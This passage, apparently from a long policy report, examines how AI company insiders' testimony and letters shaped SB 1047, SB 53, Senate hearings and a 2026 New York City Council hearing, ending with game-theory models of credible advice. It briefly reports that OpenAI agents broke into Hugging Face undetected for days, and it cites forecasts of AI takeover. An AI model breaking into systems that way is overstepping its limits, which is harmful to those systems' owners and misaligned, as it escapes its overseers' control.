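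In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she could not share everything she knew, and gave two examples that journalists had already reported. One was Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had also described. She said the release had reached tens of thousands of users, while he had said a few thousand. The other was OpenAI's rushed launch of GPT-4o after she had left.

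Hawley then asked Toner about her earlier claim that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Toner said she had to respect confidentiality obligations. She pointed to the joint safety board but did not say what Altman had told the directors.

Mitchell and Harris mostly described employees' incentives. Mitchell said promotions at Google went to people who launched products, and nobody earned one for preventing a bad headline. She and her colleagues therefore invented "model cards", documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) explains that they did so partly because staff could launch the cards like products, which would make responsible practices count toward promotion. Harris said an acquaintance found Harris's safety work interesting but never joined such a team, because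 its members had nothing to show in a performance review. Both Meta teams Harris had worked on had since disappeared.

These accounts fit what Saunders said about release dates at OpenAI. Similar accounts from three companies are better evidence of an industry-wide problem than accounts from one company, although Blumenthal and Hawley chose the witnesses.

Harris also described lobbying in Sacramento, which he had seen as an advocate after leaving Meta. He said technology lobbyists, sometimes working through industry groups, asked legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which would make a duty voluntary. He suspected that lobbyists were out of touch with chief executives who publicly asked for regulation. That cannot explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because its chief strategy officer signed the letter opposing the bill.

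#### What they asked Congress to enact

| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Toner | Transparency rules, research funding, licensed outside auditors, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, clearer liability |
| Saunders | Outside testing before and after release, whistleblower protection and a government contact for whistleblowers, an independent oversight body |
| Mitchell | Research grants, compulsory documentation of data and models, support for auditing, stronger whistleblower protection |
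| Harris | Licensing and registration, liability, hard-to-remove markers on AI-generated content, no exemption for open models |

SB 1047 already contained versions of three of Toner's requests: transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection. Harris wanted licensing, registration and liability, but said California, which had a budget deficit, could not afford to enforce them. OpenAI had also told California to leave frontier AI to Congress, but Harris wanted federal action because it could be stricter.

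The witnesses disagreed about the danger. Saunders thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within three years. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and that trying to build it might be a mistake. Harris, who trained as a sociologist, said he had attended conferences full of computer scientists trying to prevent human extinction, and that their policy requests almost entirely agreed with his.

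That overlap makes it less likely that the requests came only from people who feared extinction. But it is not independent confirmation, because the senators had published their framework before the hearing and three of the four witnesses praised it.

#### How senators questioned them

Seven senators asked questions, and none challenged a witness's facts or motives. Nobody asked Saunders how he knew about the security flaws, how long they had lasted or whether OpenAI had fixed them. OpenAI had no witness on the panel to answer him.

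Hawley's questions drew a more careful judgement from Toner than a campaign letter would normally contain. He read her Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and consulted outside experts before releasing them, and asked whether that was accurate. Toner said it could be, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said she would be seriously concerned if the company's most aggressive predictions about its progress were right, and less so if they were wrong.

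John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed Harris on what licensing would achieve and asked why ordinary contract and injury law was not enough. Toner replied that the law did not make clear who, from developer to user, was responsible when AI caused harm. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the government could regulate a technology it did not understand, a concern close to OpenAI's objection to state oversight. Mitchell thought the government could hire experts but could not easily match industry pay, and Toner also blamed slow hiring procedures.

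Another witness, Harris, challenged Mitchell, saying that her employer, Hugging Face, still hosted copies of an image generator that Stanford researchers had linked to child sexual abuse material in its training data. Mitchell, who was testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known and would follow up.

### The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council were invited to sit as a single committee, for the first time since 2022, to consider AI bills backed by the Speaker, Julie Menin. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic four weeks earlier, testified voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified under subpoena.

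Four current employees spoke for their companies: Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. They testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did not appear despite a subpoena, which Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce.

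#### The bills under discussion

The Council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The main proposals would:

- require companies to disclose information about their AI tools;
- require outside approval of some systems before anyone could use them in the city;
- provide for a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system that was out of control;
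- let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances;
- give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies paid for violations they had reported.

Coxon said the kill switch might help in the short term but would not be enough, and that developers needed to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. His assessment was probably more useful to the Council than a general endorsement because it concerned a particular measure on which members might vote.

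#### What the former employees said

Coxon said that AI now wrote most code at the leading companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his last work at Anthropic as an attempt to "automate" himself. These were recent observations about how the companies worked, whereas his statement that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI was a forecast.

Kokotajlo told the Council that AI safety was "more like psychology than engineering", because companies train their models rather than design them in detail. He cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as evidence that developers could miss a problem. The agents' safety scores had looked reasonable, he said, and OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. He had left OpenAI in 2024, so he was interpreting an incident that others had already made public.

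Turner's account was the most specific. He had left Google DeepMind that summer over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He told the Council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed the contract. Turner named the people involved and described a document, so the Council could check his story. His account concerned a military contract rather than any of the ten bills, but it was relevant to whether employees can rely on internal channels.

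Menin asked how to balance safety against competition with China. Turner replied, based on his view of the technology, that the United States might be building its own adversary in AI that did not share human goals. Toner had drawn on her research at Georgetown to answer a similar question from Hawley in 2024, arguing that China was regulating its own companies and was not about to overtake American ones.

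#### The exchange over catastrophic risk

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk from AI. Dwyer said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said a company should not train a model unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could control it. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", the Texas television station KSAT reported.

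Menin concluded that none of the four companies could give a figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which Toner quoted to the Senate. Among the former employees, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and Coxon thought a loss of control more likely than not. Such large differences suggest that these are personal judgements, and Toner had told senators that there was no neutral way to settle them.

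Dwyer was therefore right that the Council would not have learned much from a percentage. Her proposed standard was more useful because lawmakers could turn it into a legal test. But somebody would have to decide whether a company's case was strong enough, and the Hugging Face attack was a good reason not to leave that decision to OpenAI.

Menin also asked about Sam Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. Her two answers are consistent if Altman meant harms well short of catastrophe.

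#### OpenAI's answer on retaliation

Four days before the hearing, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Asked about the dismissals, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. She said OpenAI had "strong internal policies that protect against retaliation for employees that report safety concerns", according to Dugan of the Wall Street Journal.

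Dwyer's oath added little, because she did not know why OpenAI had dismissed them. A policy against retaliation is also weak evidence that a company follows it. To learn more, the Council would have needed the dismissal records or a witness who had taken part in the decision.

Friend, who had lobbied against SB 1047 for Google in 2024, told the Council that Google wanted a comprehensive federal framework. Graham said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported guardrails such as outside evaluation. So by 2026, the companies and their former staff disagreed more about whether to slow down than about testing.

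### Testimony compared with letters

The September 2024 statement showed that more than a hundred people supported SB 1047 but gave lawmakers almost nothing to investigate. Saunders and Turner each described specific events that lawmakers could investigate by requesting documents. Questioning can also reveal doubts, as it did with Coxon on the kill switch.

However, lawmakers choose their witnesses, usually for a purpose. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted support for their framework, and Menin, who had invited Coxon, wanted to pass her bills. None of the four Senate witnesses opposed regulation, although Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI had signed a letter against SB 1047 and could have argued the other side. Letters have selection effects too, but anyone who hears about one can usually ask to sign.

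The most important difference between the hearings and the 2024 statement is who took part. The statement was signed by 37 current employees of companies that opposed SB 1047. At the Senate hearing, none of the witnesses still worked for the company they had come to discuss. In New York, the current employees on the company panel represented their employers. Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, probably knew much more about Anthropic's latest models than Coxon did, but he gave the Council the company's position.

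A current employee has good reason to sign a letter rather than testify. She can check every word of a letter before signing, but at a hearing a senator's unexpected question might lead her to reveal something confidential. California's whistleblower law protects testimony to a public body only if she reasonably believes she is revealing a breach of the law. Mitchell told the Senate that an employee thinking of speaking out is alone against a rich company and its lawyers, with nobody to call for advice. Former employees face some of the same limits, but a subpoena may help them, because confidentiality agreements usually allow legally compelled testimony.

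How much an insider can explain at a hearing depends on the time allowed. The Senate gave four witnesses a whole session, but the Assembly privacy committee set a two-minute limit for SB 1047. Under that limit, an insider could probably explain more in a letter.

### Are former employees good witnesses?

Companies can object that former employees' information is out of date and that many of them now campaign for a cause, though these objections apply more to some witnesses than to others.

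| Witness | Time since leaving the company | Possible interest or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Four weeks | Wanted an industry-wide slowdown; had held OpenAI shares |
| Turner | A few months | Opposed Google's Pentagon contract |
| Saunders | Seven months | Had campaigned for SB 1047 |
| Toner | Ten months | Had long worked on AI safety policy |
| Harris | Roughly a year | Advised a group that drafts technology bills |
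| Kokotajlo | Two and a half years | Ran a non-profit that had supported SB 53 |
| Mitchell | Three and a half years | Worked for a company that hosts open models |

The age of an insider's knowledge matters most for claims about a company's current technology or security. By the time Saunders testified, OpenAI may have fixed every flaw he described. But he also said that OpenAI had publicly claimed to take security seriously while those flaws existed. If so, his account was still relevant to whether lawmakers should trust the company's assurances without outside checks. OpenAI was also in a much better position than Saunders to show that it had fixed the flaws.

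Some witnesses may also have had personal grievances. Google had dismissed Mitchell, and Toner left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Altman. Blumenthal therefore oversimplified when he described all four witnesses as people who had left over safety concerns. Hawley responded that executives had a stronger interest in defending their products than former staff had in criticising them. That is a fair point about money, but people can also exaggerate for a cause they believe in.

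A witness's motives matter less when lawmakers can check the claim. If Turner sent the 25 pages, his opposition to the contract does not make them less real. Nobody can check his one-in-three estimate in the same way, so his judgement and possible biases matter much more in assessing it.

Menin's proposal to pay whistleblowers a share of fines would give companies another reason to question whistleblowers' motives. Anthropic had already warned in 2024 that broad whistleblower protection would encourage spurious complaints. But whistleblowers would be paid only if the city recovered a fine, so the payment would reward reports that led to a proven violation, not reports that were merely alarming.

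## What lawmakers changed, cited and ignored

California's Legislature does not publish who asked for a change to a bill. In 2025, reporters tried to find out who had narrowed the whistleblower clause in SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, officials released letters that companies and organisations had sent to committees but withheld direct communications with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, under an exemption that allows secrecy without requiring it. Anyone measuring insiders' influence therefore has to work from successive versions of the bills, committee analyses and lawmakers' own statements.

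Four questions help to test a claim that insiders influenced a decision:

- Did they speak before lawmakers acted?
- Did a lawmaker or an official document cite them?
- Does the change match what they asked for?
- What else could explain it?

If lawmakers changed a bill before an employee asked for the change, the request didn't influence them, but a change made afterward may have had other causes. A citation shows that somebody read the employee's words, but committee staff also quote people to support decisions they have already made. A match between a request and a change is better evidence of influence when the request was specific, because many people make general requests.

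### SB 1047's whistleblower clause

Wiener's bill protected whistleblowers before AI company employees had published any letter. The version of 20 March 2024, analysed by the state Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), barred developers from preventing employees from telling the attorney general that the company was breaking the bill's rules, or punishing them for doing so. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 therefore cannot be the reason the bill had a whistleblower clause, but it might be the reason lawmakers expanded it.

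The whistleblower clause still had its March scope when the Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June, two weeks after the letter. The version that passed, California Legislature's *SB 1047*, was much broader and also covered contractors, reports to the Labor Commissioner and dangers that did not break any rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) lists anonymous internal reporting among the final terms.

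Staff of the California State Assembly's privacy committee opened their June analysis with three paragraphs from the letter. They misdated it by two days and left out the signers from Google DeepMind. They then presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen what the signers called the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they knew. That day's amendments did not include the wider clause, which staff listed as something Wiener had agreed to work out with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

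Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, gave the best evidence that insiders influenced the legislation. She told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. "Employees must be able to report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation," she said, and she did not want the protection limited to risks that people already understood.

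The new wording also matched the signers' complaint that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, when many AI risks were not yet illegal. But lawmakers did not adopt most of the signers' proposals. The bill gave employees no right to criticise a company publicly and no independent expert body to report to.

The Vox articles of May 2024 about OpenAI's exit agreements could also have prompted the expansion, but they relied on former employees and leaked documents, so they are not really a competing explanation. A better one is that the change was politically easy for legislators. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said almost nothing about the whistleblower clause in their long letters to lawmakers. Anthropic objected, but it was only one company, and it wanted other changes more.

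The June analysis also shows why a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. Staff quoted the employees to explain why the bill mattered, but when explaining two of the committee's changes, they quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, on what was wrong with particular safety duties. One change made the bill stricter by removing the exemption for models certified in advance as safe, and the other made it milder by narrowing the shutdown requirement.

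The committee passed the bill 8–0, but the letter at the top of the analysis evidently did not persuade everyone who received it. Joe Patterson, the vice-chair, and two other Republicans did not vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024).

### The August 2024 amendments

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with another set of amendments. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) gives the usual explanation for them in its headline. Anthropic had sent its requests to the committee's chair three weeks earlier, so readers can compare them with the amendments.

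| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| No state enforcement over weak safety plans before harm occurs | Partly granted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Granted, though a Board of Frontier Models remained |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
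| Protect only direct employees who report false statements about a safety plan or a failure to follow it | Mostly refused: contractors and reports of dangerous models stayed in |

Lawmakers gave Anthropic more on enforcement than on whistleblowers. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on the website of the bill's supporters, they did relax one whistleblower rule by letting contractors use the developer's internal reporting process instead of running their own. The same amendments tightened the audit rules, so that auditors would have to follow binding state regulations and the attorney general could seek penalties from those who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

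The employees' public statements cannot have caused the changes to the safety duties. In June they had asked for nothing concerning those duties. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to legislators a week after the amendments, and the larger group of employees published their statement when the bill was already on Governor Newsom's desk. Before the amendments, Kokotajlo had told The Markup that he supported the bill and had praised its whistleblower protections and steps towards transparency, but he did not ask for particular changes.

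Others besides Anthropic influenced the changes. In July, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter against the bill, and Wiener publicly thanked AI developers for criticism that had led to earlier amendments. Anthropic's requests most closely match the changes lawmakers made, but Wiener may already have decided to give up the division.

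### The veto

Newsom had the employees' statement for 20 days before he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Axios reported that he also objected to the bill ignoring whether a system operated in "high-risk environments" and applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". KQED noted that he had already approved more than a dozen AI bills on specific risks. He called that year's other proposals "thoughtful", which irritated thezvi, who wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that SB 1047 was by far the most thoughtful.

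None of the passages that legislative staff and journalists quoted from Newsom's message mentions the employees or the whistleblower clause. The objection he presented as decisive was to selecting models by cost and size. The employees had told him in their short statement that companies could feasibly test for severe harms, but they had not defended that way of selecting models, so he could reach his conclusion without answering them.

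Some supporters thought Newsom's stated reason for the veto was a pretext. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held it, since critics had mostly feared that the bill would burden small developers. That goes too far, because some opponents did want the state to regulate uses instead of models, and the expert group Newsom convened after the veto also worried about rules that miss small but risky developers.

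#### "The last person on the call"

Earlier in September, Newsom had described the decision differently. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes an interview in which he called SB 1047 one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is. Taken literally, this puts anyone who relies on a public letter at a disadvantage, because signing one does not get them on a call with him.

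He made the remark offhand, though, while explaining how deeply the bill had divided people, and it does not show that the final caller decided the matter. There is no public log of his calls, so the public doesn't know whether he spoke to any of the signers.

Newsom knew that insiders disagreed. At a symposium in May, he said the state should respond to AI inventors who insisted on regulation, such as Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, but he warned legislators not to "chase a shiny object". When he announced his veto of SB 1047, he said he was working on AI policy with Fei-Fei Li, a former Google insider who had left the company years earlier, ran an AI start-up and had opposed the bill.

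#### Whom opponents in Congress cited

The bill's best-known opponents in Congress also relied on Li. Nancy Pelosi, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, called her "California's top AI academic and researcher", and the letter from California members of Congress cited her article. Zoe Lofgren instead based her argument on what companies might do if the bill passed.

Pelosi and the California delegation had made their cases by 19 August, before Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote their letter and three weeks before the larger group published theirs, so they could not have rebutted either one. They could have discussed the June letter, which Assembly staff had quoted at length, but that letter was about contracts and whistleblowing, while the lawmakers were arguing about open models and the economy.

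### Who else was pressing lawmakers

The employees were a small part of the large campaigns for and against SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state officials from January to June 2024. That total covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, and the amount spent on this bill alone is unknown. Michigan Public (2024) lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta among those who lobbied against it. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 opponents on the industry side.

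Some opponents were politicians whom Newsom, a Democrat, had reason to listen to. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Lofgren personally lobbied lawmakers. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, opposed the bill, and so did London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, who feared for the city's economy. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources also pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. The sources supported the bill and had just lost, so their account of the governor's motives deserves caution.

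The public mostly favoured the bill, though the level of support depended heavily on how the question was worded. Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. After opponents published a poll with loaded questions, the two sides agreed on neutral wording, and Californians then supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent. The California figure is more reliable for Newsom's purposes, because it covers people who could vote for or against him and both sides had accepted the question.

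The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, asked Newsom to sign it. The state council of the Service Employees International Union had been listed as a supporter since June.

Newsom vetoed the bill despite support from AI company employees, public opinion, unions, film stars and two of the most famous scientists in the field. The veto suggests that these supporters together could not outweigh the bill's opponents or his own doubts, but it is poor evidence that he gave employees less weight than the others.

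Like the employees, the actors had more success on issues affecting their own work than on catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA had already won legal protection against AI copies of its members' work, a subject on which actors were the obvious people to ask, but it did not succeed on catastrophic risk. Employees got the wider clause on their own right to report, but the bill containing it failed.

### SB 53

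Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, keeping the least disputed parts of SB 1047, the vetoed bill. California Legislature records show that the 27 March version covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It left out the safety plans, audits and penalties that companies had contested. After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of SB 1047, had suggested that supporters split the bill into smaller pieces and had named whistleblower protection as one that might succeed.

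The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no opposition in time for its hearing on 8 April. Its staff called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when companies put growth or profit first. Wiener told the committee that innovation required talented people to have "the freedom to speak their minds". But the staff named no insider, cited neither the June 2024 letter nor the September statement, and listed only organisations as supporters.

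By then, employees' complaints were widely known. The bill's sponsors wrote that company contracts might stop researchers from reporting a danger, as the "Right to Warn" signers had argued, and did not need to credit anyone for the argument. A search for citations would miss this kind of influence, which is also hard to separate from the effects of press coverage and the sponsors' own campaigning.

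#### The expert report

The safety duties returned through a different process. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and others to propose a framework for frontier models. In their final report, published in June 2025, they wrote that insiders help in "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability", according to the San Francisco Public Press, and recommended protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees.

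In July, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report by Newsom's advisers had given him the go-ahead. Wiener's office also linked the new version to that report, and said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. California Legislature staff quoted the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is the academic Yoshua Bengio, on the danger of waiting for better evidence. Lawmakers thus cited scholars and the companies' own promises in support of the safety duties. Newsom did not need employees to tell him that testing was feasible once his advisers had recommended transparency about it.

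#### The September narrowing

The Senate had passed the early version of the bill 37–0. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, Wiener accepted the amendments that limited the protection to employees in safety roles. Earlier drafts had covered all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. The changes were so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to its privacy committee, which met on 11 September. According to CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan set the same strict limits on witnesses as in 2024.

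Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about how they might be harmed if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, arguing that protecting too many people would invite abuse. Gandhi was well placed to know what the companies had asked for, but as a sponsor he also had reason to present the compromise favourably. Wiener's staff confirmed talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

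Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not remember the details of the late amendments that narrowed the bill, and his office declined to name who had been involved. Two groups that had supported the early draft, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, said they were disappointed. There is no sign that the companies' employees took part in this argument. They had the most at stake but may not have known about it, since the changes took a few days at the end of the session.

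Employees covered by the law may report a catastrophic danger before anybody is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the damage in one respect when it reports that the law usually protects an employee only after a death or injury. Some of the incidents the law defines require harm, but the law uses them only to determine which employees it covers. Wiener, whom the outlet portrays as unfamiliar with his own bill, was roughly right when he said that the protection applied "before or after".

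Insiders also gained from some of the changes since the spring. To qualify, a danger now had to threaten more than 50 people, down from more than 100, and the ban on silencing now also applied to contracts with covered employees.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. Insiders had argued for a whistleblower law before either bill reached him. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but companies had reduced the number of people it covered, against the advice of the experts he had appointed.

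### The federal and New York City whistleblower bills

After the 2024 veto, a lawyer wrote in National Law Review that the remaining protections were a patchwork that varied with an employee's company and state. Senator Charles Grassley's federal bill of May 2025 would fill many of those gaps. Insiders had already spoken up in 2024, when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission and witnesses at a Senate hearing that September asked for stronger protection.

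Nine months before he introduced the bill, Grassley questioned Sam Altman about the agreements described in the insiders' complaint, which is good evidence that they helped to interest him in AI companies. The bill also matches their complaint, because it would protect reports of dangers as well as crimes. But Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws for many industries over several decades, and might have written this one anyway. The bill had not left committee a year later, so it shows much less about how much weight Congress gives insiders than an enacted law would.

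New York's legislators had already tried to write whistleblower rules into the RAISE Act. The final version leaves AI employees to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Because that law is broader than California's, New York lost less by dropping its special clause than California would have.

New York City's proposal to share fines with whistleblowers is the hardest to trace to insiders. Three insiders testified to the Council on 5 October 2026, but its Speaker, Julie Menin, already backed the bills, so their testimony could at most affect later changes and votes. The "Right to Warn" signers had not asked for payment. The proposal resembles the federal rewards for people who report securities violations, so Council members could have borrowed the idea without help from AI employees.

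### How Wiener uses insiders' evidence

Scott Wiener has written more AI legislation than any other lawmaker in this history. In *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, from his 2026 campaign for Congress, he promises federal protection for "the engineers and researchers inside these companies who see real risks firsthand". He doesn't mention these employees when he argues for minimum safety standards and outside checks on the companies. Instead, he says that every major developer has already promised to protect the public and that it is time to make those promises law.

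Saunders and Kokotajlo made that second argument in August 2024, but Wiener may not have learned it from them, since Assembly staff had made a similar point in June.

In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on AI companies to agree to slow development under the supervision of outside verifiers. Wiener's office cited OpenAI's new Astra model, which had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It did not cite the employees' July letter on the same subject.

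Employees still contributed to that argument. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worked on its investigation of the attack. Lawmakers were using what insiders had found in company-approved work rather than their criticism of the company.

### Whistleblower clauses and safety duties

| Decision | Did insiders speak first? | Did officials cite them? | Did the change match their request? | Main rival explanation |
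|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider SB 1047 whistleblower clause, 2024 | Yes | Yes, by staff and Bauer-Kahan | Largely | Most companies did not resist |
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Only on whistleblowing | No known case | No | Requests from Anthropic and start-ups |
| Veto, 2024 | Yes | Not in the quoted passages | No | Lobbying and Newsom's own objections |
| SB 53 whistleblower clause, 2025 | Yes | As a group, not by name | Largely at first, partly in the end | Expert report and company pressure |
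| SB 53 safety duties, 2025 | Yes | Staff cited academics | Broadly | Expert report and existing company practice |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Yes | Indirectly, in questions to OpenAI | Largely, but not enacted | Grassley's long interest in the subject |
| New York City reward bill | Yes, on whistleblowing in general | Council called them as witnesses | Not a request in the 2024 letter | Existing federal rewards |

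Insiders appear to have influenced whistleblower clauses more than safety duties. The evidence is strongest for the 2024 expansion, where the order of events, the staff analysis, the wording and Bauer-Kahan's explanation all suggest that insiders had an effect. Their influence on SB 53 is plausible but less well supported, and no lawmaker has credited employees with any particular safety duty.

Expertise could explain this difference. Employees know best what their contracts forbid, while legislators who want to know how to regulate a model can also ask academics, auditors and the companies. But employees also made much more specific requests about whistleblowing than about safety duties. Their September statement came too late to change SB 1047's text and proposed no changes to it. Few insiders gave legislators advice on safety duties in time for them to accept or reject it.

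Company resistance fits the record at least as well. Lawmakers expanded the whistleblower clause in 2024, when most large companies ignored it. They narrowed it in 2025, when the companies' trade associations attacked it, even though Newsom's experts had recommended a broad clause. If insiders' standing on the subject had been decisive, the clause should have survived intact. But these are only two bills, with the same author and many of the same legislators, and the Legislature withheld records of the conversations that would distinguish between the explanations.

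## Research on why an insider's dissent might persuade

The history of these bills does not settle how much weight an insider's opinion deserves. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a listener should believe someone who is better informed but may have motives of their own, and psychologists have tested when people do believe such a person.

### Cheap talk

A legislator usually cannot check an employee's opinion of a bill, and the employee may lose nothing by giving it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It shows that when the two want different things, the sender can credibly reveal only the rough range in which the truth lies.

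Suppose the risk from AI is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, and an employee who knows the risk wants rules 10 points stricter. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules they want. If the legislator took exact numbers at face value, the employee would overstate the risk by 10 points, so the legislator should not trust exact numbers.

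The employee can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 30. The legislator would then set the strictness at 65 or 15, the middle of each range. If the risk is exactly 30, the employee wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from both responses, so the employee has no reason to lie when the risk is higher or lower. An employee who wanted rules at least 25 points stricter than the legislator did would always say "high", and the legislator would learn nothing.

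A signature on a letter is a similarly rough message. A legislator learns more from it if the signer might have refused to sign a letter backing a worse bill. According to Crawford and Sobel, communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

### Costly signals and hard evidence

Employees who risk their jobs to back a bill send a costly signal of their sincerity. Losing a job hurts a sincere signer as much as an insincere one, but the sincere signer gets something in return, such as a better chance of a law she believes in, so she has more reason to take the risk.

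Making a personal sacrifice to speak out is good evidence that someone is sincere. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, for example, makes it hard to doubt that he meant what he said, but it does not make his forecast of catastrophe any more likely to be right.

Evidence that others can verify avoids this problem. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a listener should treat silence as bad news, because anyone with good evidence would show it. By that reasoning, a legislator could be suspicious of a company that is free to publish its safety tests and does not, though the company may only be protecting trade secrets. The legislator cannot draw the same conclusion about an employee whose contract forbids her to publish them.

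### Advice that runs against a bias

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may benefit from consulting biased advisers. An adviser who always leans against regulation tells a legislator little by opposing another bill, but if the same adviser supports one, the reasons must have been strong enough to overcome the bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

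The best theoretical case for listening to AI company staff is that advice is more persuasive when it goes against the adviser's known bias, but staff may be biased either way. An employee's pay and loyalty may bias her against a bill that her company opposes. If she took the job because she feared AI, she may be biased in favour of the bill. It would be more surprising for a safety researcher known to favour regulation to ask for a veto than to support the bill.

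### A worked example

A hypothetical legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a bill's claims about risk are right. She then receives a letter from company staff supporting the bill. How much she should change her mind depends on how much more likely the staff would be to send such a letter if the claims were right than if they were wrong.

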